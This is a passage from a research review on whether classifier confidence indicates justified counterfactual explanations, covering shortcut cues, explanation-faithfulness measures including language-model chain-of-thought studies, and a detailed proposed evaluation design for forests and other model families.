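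Carter and colleagues recommend ensembles, which need larger sufficient subsets because each subset must contain enough evidence for several networks at once. They also recommend input dropout, which blanks a random 20% of pixels during training and testing. Input dropout also enlarged the sufficient subsets. It lowered the ResNet18's accuracy on ordinary images from 95.2% to 94.2%, but raised its accuracy on images with added noise, blur and other corruptions from 75.1% to 80.4%. Neither method removes a misleading cue from the training data, so Carter and colleagues also call for more careful curation.

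### A misleading cue in ordinary data

Some misleading cues are easy for people to see. Carter and colleagues cite a 2017 news article about a cancer classifier that was highly accurate on test images but based its decisions on whether a ruler was visible. Rulers appeared when dermatologists already suspected cancer, so a visible ruler predicted the label.

They give no confidence scores for this classifier, but its confidence was probably high, because ordinary training raises the score of the correct class wherever a cue predicts it. In their own ImageNet experiment, Inception v3 was at least 90% confident about a photograph of a traffic light, even when the only visible pixels showed sky.

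A cancer photograph with a ruler in it resembles many training photographs, and the classifier labels it correctly. A path to a correctly classified training example should be easy to find, so Vulnerability Evaluation would not flag it, and neither would a trust score or a density estimate. All these methods check whether there is data to support a prediction. This prediction has plenty, but the data are faulty because they link cancer to rulers.

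Finding out whether a classifier relies on an irrelevant cue requires changing the cue and leaving everything else alone, for example by editing a ruler out of a skin photograph. A counterfactual explanation could do this by accident. If adding a ruler to a photograph of healthy skin changed the prediction to "cancer", the explanation would show that the classifier relies on the ruler, even though it would be bad medical advice.

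### Do confident predictions have more faithful explanations?

Even if confidence can't show that the model's evidence was sensible, it might still show that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes that evidence accurately. Researchers measure faithfulness in several ways.

*Comprehensiveness* is the drop in the model's score after removing the features that an attribution ranks highest, and *sufficiency* is the drop when only those features remain, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the formula for another measure, faithfulness correlation:

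Corr_S( s(x) − s(x without S), Σ_{j∈S} φ_j ),

where s is the model's score, S a random set of features of fixed size, and φ_j the importance that the explanation assigns to feature j. A high value means that the score falls most when the removed features have the highest total importance.

All three measures use the model's own score, which makes any correlation with confidence hard to interpret. A prediction with confidence 0.6 can lose at most 0.6, while one with confidence 0.95 can lose up to 0.95, so confident predictions can have higher comprehensiveness because of arithmetic alone. The measures also require scores for incomplete inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) considers such a test valid only if the model was trained on inputs changed in the same way. Most of the networks that Feng, Carter and their colleagues examined would not meet this condition.

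*Multi-Head Explainer* (2025) provides indirect evidence about heatmaps on a set of medical images. It measures how well the last three blocks of its explanation method agree with one another. Agreement tended to be higher when the heatmap was better and lower when the model was more confident. Confident predictions might have worse heatmaps, but this doesn't establish it, because two quantities can each correlate with a third without correlating with each other.

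#### Explanations in a language model's own words

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that models' explanations tended to be more faithful when the models were more confident. They asked 18 language models questions about people described in datasets, such as whether a patient had heart disease. Each model explained its answer and rated its confidence as high, medium or low. Other models then predicted the original model's answer for a person who differed in at most two features, with and without seeing the explanation. Their gain in accuracy from seeing the explanation measures how much it reveals about the original model's behaviour.

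| Stated confidence | Predictors' accuracy without explanation | With explanation | Gain | Model's own answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 67.4% | 79.4% | 11.9 points | 57.3% |
| Medium | 68.6% | 78.8% | 10.2 points | 58.1% |
| Low | 59.4% | 63.9% | 4.5 points | 67.8% |

The average gain differs by less than 2 points between high and medium confidence, and the models stated low confidence in only 2% of cases. The pattern also varies between models. All eight proprietary models had a larger gain at high than at medium confidence, with the widest gap for Gemini 3 Pro, at 13.3 against 4.7 points. Of the ten open-weight models, five had the larger gain at high confidence and five at medium. The last column of the table shows that the models were right most often when they stated low confidence, which is a reason not to treat stated confidence as a sign of correctness.

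Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *The Reliance Hypothesis* that the relationship nearly vanishes for individual answers. They studied chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before it answers. They damaged the reasoning, for instance by replacing one word with its opposite, and measured how much the probability of the original answer fell. A large fall means the answer depended on the written reasoning.

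Four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters answered the same multiple-choice questions in eight languages. On questions that mostly test knowledge, answers depended much less on the reasoning in languages with higher average confidence (correlation −0.97). Within a single language, an answer's confidence was almost uncorrelated with its dependence on the reasoning (−0.01). Over 216 combinations of measures and settings, the average size of the correlation was 0.47 between languages and 0.06 within them.

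The correlation within languages may be weak partly because the probabilities varied little, with the median answer already at about 1. The correlation of −0.97 rests on only eight points. Resck and colleagues suggest that models depend on their reasoning more often in languages where they have less knowledge and can't simply recall the answer.

These results conflict partly because the studies measure different things. A model that recalls an answer with near certainty may not need its written reasoning, even if it can describe its usual criteria well. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar split, in which unfaithful reasoning was more common where the model's initial belief was weak, and reasoning that left the answer unchanged occurred mostly where it was strong. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) adds that a chain of thought can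 influence the answer and still misdescribe how the model reached it.

Two other results concern correctness, which is easier to check than faithfulness. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), language models rated their own confidence from 1 to 5, and for obscure facts the rating had a correlation of only 0.134 with whether the model knew the fact. In *ViTaB-A*, Alqurnawi, Biswas and colleagues (2026) gave models a table, a question and the right answer, and asked them to cite the cells that supported it. They scored the match between confidence and accuracy as 1 minus the mean squared difference between the two. They call this score a correlation, but it measures calibration, so it can't show whether the more confident citations were right more often.

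The average scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.62. A model that always reported a confidence of 0.5 would have scored at least 0.75, because 0.5 is never more than 0.5 away from the true accuracy. When the tables were in JSON, a text format for structured data, the models picked the right cells less than 1% of the time, though their average confidence, measured from their internal probabilities, was 57%.

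## What would a study have to measure to settle the question?

Laugel deferred his question about confidence to the last chapter of his thesis, where he mostly considers the reverse question of whether justification could help show how far a prediction should be trusted. He suggests turning Vulnerability Evaluation into a new measure of uncertainty, similar to the trust score. A binary label of justified or unjustified would not be enough, because all 1,000 of his adversarial digits were justified. He also wants procedures that need less computation and give more stable results, since the current ones rely on random points and can label the same case differently from run to run.

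To settle the question, a study would have to directly compare the confidence scores that classifiers already produce at justified and unjustified points. A new confidence measure built from justification would detect unjustified regions by definition, but computing it would require the training data.

### The direct test

Local Risk Assessment already labels sampled points as justified or unjustified. To test confidence, researchers would only need to save the classifier's score for each labelled point. Laugel and colleagues have published their source code, so a pilot study should take little work.

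The main result would be the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which here is the chance that a random unjustified point has lower confidence than a random justified one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 means confidence carries no information, and anything below 0.5 means unjustified points tend to have higher confidence. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) describes the same approach for finding wrong predictions, with the confidence score treated as a classifier of failures.

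AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a user has to pick one. The study should also report recall (the share of unjustified points that a threshold rejects) and precision (the share of rejected points that are unjustified).

The study should compute the AUROC separately for each input and then average the results, because an explainer has to choose between candidates for a single input. If researchers pool the points from all inputs, confidence could look useful only because some inputs lie in areas where scores are low and unjustified regions are common.

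Points from the same region also aren't independent. In the loan case, 34 sampled points came from a single patch, which may be near hundreds of applicants. The study should therefore count each region once and record its peak confidence M(U). It would need up to about 400 independent regions to estimate the share with peak confidence above 0.9, with a margin of error of 5 percentage points. Getting that many probably means training many classifiers on fresh samples.

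The study should also repeat the test on the counterfactuals that explainers return, after discarding any that failed to change class. Testing random points is not enough, because confidence can still fail on points found by searching for high confidence, as it did on the optimised noise images of Hein and colleagues.

### What a threshold leaves behind

A detector's usefulness depends on how common unjustified points are. In the thesis, an average of 16% of the other class's area near an input was unjustified for the random forest on Boston Housing. At that rate, 160 of 1,000 candidate counterfactuals would be unjustified. Suppose a confidence threshold keeps 90% of the justified candidates and 40% of the unjustified ones. These two rates are invented because nobody has measured them.

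The threshold then keeps 756 justified and 64 unjustified candidates, so 7.8% of those it keeps are unjustified. It rejects 180 candidates, 96 of them unjustified, which gives a recall of 60% and a precision of 53%. The table applies the same invented rates to the forest's average risk on two other datasets.

| Dataset | Unjustified before filtering | Unjustified among those kept | Unjustified among those rejected |
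|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 7% | 3.2% | 31% |
| Boston Housing | 16% | 7.8% | 53% |
| German Credit | 44% | 25.9% | 83% |

On German Credit, a detector of the same quality would still leave one explanation in four unjustified.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two failure rates. *Selective risk* divides the failures among the cases kept by the number of cases kept, which gives 7.8% for Boston Housing. *Generalized risk* divides the same failures by the total number of cases, which gives 6.4%. An applicant who has received an explanation needs the selective risk. For comparing methods across all thresholds, the paper recommends averaging the generalized risk, because averaging the selective risk gives too much weight to failures with high confidence.

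They also criticise AUROC for ignoring how often the classifier fails, but for this study that is an advantage. Naive Bayes has an average risk of only 7% on Boston Housing, so if its confidence were useless and the filter rejected points at random, 7% of the kept candidates would be unjustified. That is lower than the forest's 7.8%, although only the forest's filter works. By contrast, the naive Bayes score would have an AUROC of 0.5, while a simple accept-or-reject rule with the forest's invented rates has an AUROC of 0.75.

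*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) warns against judging confidence scores without considering the classifier that produced them. The study should report both the AUROC and the remaining risk separately for each model family. It should include logistic regression and nearest neighbour with k = 1 as checks, because neither has unjustified regions and any that the procedure reports for them are errors.

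### Getting the labels right

Sampling can mislabel points, and wrong labels distort the AUROC. Suppose the true value is 0.90, but 30% of the points labelled unjustified are really justified and 5% of those labelled justified are really unjustified. If these errors have nothing to do with confidence, the measured AUROC is

0.5 + (0.90 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.30 − 0.05) = 0.76.

The errors probably depend on confidence. Sparse samples can make a justified point in a narrow part of its region look disconnected from the data. Such a point lies close to a boundary, where a continuous score is low, so the mistake makes confidence look better than it is. A large ε makes confidence look worse than it is, because it hides small pockets that a confidence threshold would have caught if the score is smooth.

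#### Known pockets

Exact labels would avoid this problem, and they can be computed for small forests. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2023), in *Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests*, list every cell of a forest by intersecting each leaf of the first tree with each leaf of the second, discarding the empty intersections, and continuing with the next tree. The score is constant within a cell, so researchers could join neighbouring cells of the same class into decision regions and check which regions contain a correctly classified training example. This would give every label and every M(U) without sampling.

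The number of cells grows exponentially, and in tests on ordinary forests it passed a million with only a handful of trees. With only two features, however, a full forest is still manageable. For example, 200 trees with 50 leaves each make 9,800 cuts. Split evenly between the features, these cuts form a grid of about 24 million rectangles, which a computer can label one by one. A study could therefore settle the question exactly for forests of realistic size on half-moons, but not on loan data.

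With artificial data, a researcher can also write a classifier by hand that has unjustified regions of known size and confidence, then check whether the sampling finds them. This tests only the sampling procedure, because the researcher chose the confidence. To learn how confident classifiers usually are in unjustified regions, the study has to train classifiers and measure their confidence in the regions that result.

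#### Sample size and dimension

For other models, the study should repeat the labelling with several values of ε and of the number of points, n, and report how many labels change. Laugel tried this on four half-moons inputs and found that the estimated risk R_x varied a lot for small n and levelled off as n grew. A stable result can still be wrong if a region is too thin to detect at any of the sample sizes used.

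The researchers could correct some of the false alarms with a second check. Whenever sampling labels a point unjustified, they could run Fawzi and colleagues' path search from that point to several correctly classified training examples. A path that stays in the class would show that the label was wrong.

*CARE* uses a faster approximation that clusters the training data once instead of clustering new samples for every counterfactual. This assumes that adding one point hardly changes the clusters. But the clusters link only real examples, so a justified point far from all of them, such as the applicant with £10 million, could look disconnected. The approximation is therefore better suited to screening than to labelling points for this study.

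Researchers could test when sampling becomes inaccurate by training a forest on two features, labeling its regions exactly, and then adding random features that the forest ignores. The correct labels would still depend only on the first two features, so the researchers could count how many labels sampling gets wrong with 10, 30 and 58 features. The study should report results for real tables only up to the number of features where this error becomes large.

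### Ruling out other explanations

A high AUROC would show that low confidence is associated with missing justification, but not that confidence adds anything to simpler signals. Suppose the bank's confidence is 0.55 in the middle of the £37,000 patch, £1,000 from the nearest refusal. The earlier formula for the rest of the income range also gives 0.55 at £46,000, which is justified and equally close to a boundary. A threshold of 0.6 would remove the patch along with all the justified incomes below about £47,000. A rule requiring every counterfactual to lie at least £2,000 inside its region would do the same, and an explainer can check that using only predicted classes.

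The study should therefore compare justified and unjustified points at the same distance from the boundary. If the AUROC then falls to 0.5, confidence was only measuring that distance. Researchers should also match points on their distance from the input, because counterfactuals further away tend to be justified more often, as in the thesis, and may also have higher confidence.

#### Searching exhaustively

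HCLS can stop at a local maximum, so the study also needs an exact search, which is simple for a forest with known cells. As Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada explain, the closest point in a cell keeps the input's value for each feature where that value is within the cell's range, and otherwise takes the nearest edge of the cell. In the three-tree forest, the closest point to the input (2, 5) in the empty cell is (4, 5), at a distance of 2. The study would repeat this calculation for every cell with a score of at least t and keep the closest point overall, which is the exact answer for an explainer that uses t as its threshold.

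The study should run the exact search for the highest score and HCLS on the same inputs with the same budget. If only HCLS returns unjustified points, the climbing is the cause. If both do, high confidence itself leads into unjustified regions.

Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada also propose a faster method, LIRE, which searches only the cells that contain real data, so it would skip the empty cell. Since each cell is convex, any point LIRE returns is justified if its cell contains a correctly classified training example. Including LIRE in the study would show how much farther from the input an explanation has to be to be justified when the explainer has the data.

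#### Calibration and rival measures

The study should record confidence before and after calibration. Temperature scaling can't change the AUROC in a two-class problem, so a change would point to a mistake in the analysis. The study should also compare recall before and after calibration, both at fixed thresholds, where scaling can affect it, and at thresholds that keep the same share of candidates.

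The obvious rivals are distance to the training data and disagreement among separately trained models. Forests offer another, because their trees can take into account how many examples each leaf holds. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Random Forests* (2020), a tree's probability for a class is

(n_y + 1) / (n + K),

where n is the number of training examples in the leaf, n_y the number that belong to the class, and K the number of classes. In the three-tree forest, each leaf that covers the empty cell holds a single red example, so every tree gives red a probability of 2/3 instead of 1. If the leaves at (14, 5) hold 48 red examples each, their probability is 0.98. The corrected confidence separates two points that had identical scores before.

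Splitting the uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts would hide this signal, though. All three trees give a probability of 2/3 in the empty cell, so the epistemic part is zero and all 0.92 bits count as aleatoric, as if the cell contained similar cases with mixed outcomes. The correction may also help less in a large forest of fully grown trees, where small leaves are common everywhere.

For a fair comparison, researchers would first predict justification from the rival measures alone and then add confidence. If adding confidence makes the predictions more accurate for classifiers and datasets not used in fitting, it provides information that the rival measures don't.

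### Does filtering improve explanations?

Researchers need a second test to determine whether explainers should aim for high confidence. They should compare pairs of counterfactuals that are equally far from the same input, one with high confidence and one with low. A higher confidence threshold usually puts counterfactuals farther from the input, so comparing filtered with unfiltered ones would mix the effect of confidence with that of distance.

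#### Plausibility

Common measures of plausibility can disagree even in a simple case. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) measures plausibility by the average distance from the counterfactual to all training examples of its class. Suppose half the customers who repaid earn £40,000 and half earn £80,000. A counterfactual at £60,000, where there are no customers, is on average £20,000 away from these customers. One at £40,000 is also £20,000 away on average, because half the customers are at zero distance and half are £40,000 away, so the measure can't distinguish an empty gap from the middle of a cluster.

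*CONFEX* (2025) averages over only the closest 10% of examples, which gives £20,000 for the gap and zero for the cluster, so its average is a better choice. *CONFEX* also measures stability in the same way as Dutta and colleagues. Stability would be a poor outcome measure for this test because its formula includes confidence, so more confident counterfactuals would score well almost automatically. Sokol and colleagues similarly warn that using the same flawed distance to generate and evaluate counterfactuals can produce highly misleading results.

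#### Survival after retraining

According to *Target-confidence Recourse Using tSeTlin machines* (2026), earlier work consistently finds that counterfactuals with higher confidence tend to be more robust. Its method lets users ask for a particular confidence level and includes the cost of the change in the search. The second test would check whether higher-confidence counterfactuals are still more robust when the cost is equal.

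For each pair, the researchers could train 100 new classifiers on fresh samples and count how many still give the desired class. They should also test the effect of small errors in following the advice, such as a salary £1,000 short of the target.

*A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) provides a strong alternative to compare with a single model's confidence. Its method requires an ensemble to agree on the target class to at least a chosen degree, and penalises counterfactuals in areas less dense than the median training example. If agreement among models predicts survival better than one model's confidence at equal distance, there is little reason to rely on the single score. The models that provide the consensus must be different from those used to test survival, or the comparison will unfairly favour consensus.

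#### Users' decisions

More plausible explanations don't necessarily help people more. In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) asked 100 people to play zookeepers and work out which plants made a pack of aliens grow. After every two of the game's 12 rounds, each player saw which choices would have worked better. One group saw the closest counterfactuals, while the other saw only counterfactuals taken from the training data, which the researchers counted as plausible.

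Kuhl and colleagues expected the second group to learn more, but it learned less. The two groups reported no difference in how they experienced the explanations. The researchers suggest that people find a counterfactual plausible when it resembles what they did, so participants may have found the closest counterfactuals more plausible. Because the two groups' counterfactuals differed in both distance and plausibility, the study can't separate the effects of the two. It also used a single decision tree, so it can't show what happens when a counterfactual comes from an unjustified pocket.

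A follow-up could use a classifier with known unjustified regions and keep all counterfactuals equally distant from the original cases. Some participants would see high-confidence counterfactuals and others low-confidence ones, with the confidence score visible to half of each group. They would then predict the classifier's decisions on new cases. Someone who has learned that £36,000 is enough should predict the decision at £40,000, where the advice misleads. The researchers should also record how often people accept justified and unjustified advice. If showing the score raises both rates equally, it increases trust without helping people tell the two kinds of advice apart.

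### What each result would mean

The researchers should fix their criteria before they see any results. The cutoffs below are examples, and the right ones depend on how much harm an unjustified explanation would do.

| Role of confidence | Results that would support it |
|---|---|
| Detector on its own | In every model family, the AUROC within inputs is at least 0.95, and one threshold chosen in advance rejects 90% of unjustified points while keeping 90% of justified ones. This also holds for points that a search chose for their high scores. |
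| One input among several | The AUROC stays clearly above 0.5 after matching on distance, and adding confidence to the rival measures improves detection on new classifiers and datasets. |
| No use as a detector | After matching, the AUROC lies close to 0.5 with a narrow margin of error, or adding confidence to the rivals brings no improvement. |

At the 16% base rate, a detector that just met the recall requirement in the first row would keep 756 justified and 16 unjustified candidates, so about 2% of the explanations it kept would be unjustified.

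The answer could well differ between model families. If a threshold worked for support vector machines but failed for forests, a bank that knew its model was a support vector machine could use the threshold. An outside explainer with only black-box access would have to assume the model came from the family where the threshold performs worst. If the AUROC for some family fell clearly below 0.5, as the naive Bayes example suggests it might, a threshold would do harm by removing justified counterfactuals and keeping unjustified ones.

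The second test should be judged separately. If confident counterfactuals remain valid after retraining more often than less confident ones at the same distance from the original input, a bank has a reason to prefer them, even if confidence is useless for detecting unjustified regions. If the advantage disappears at equal distance, the bank could get the same benefit by recommending a slightly larger change.
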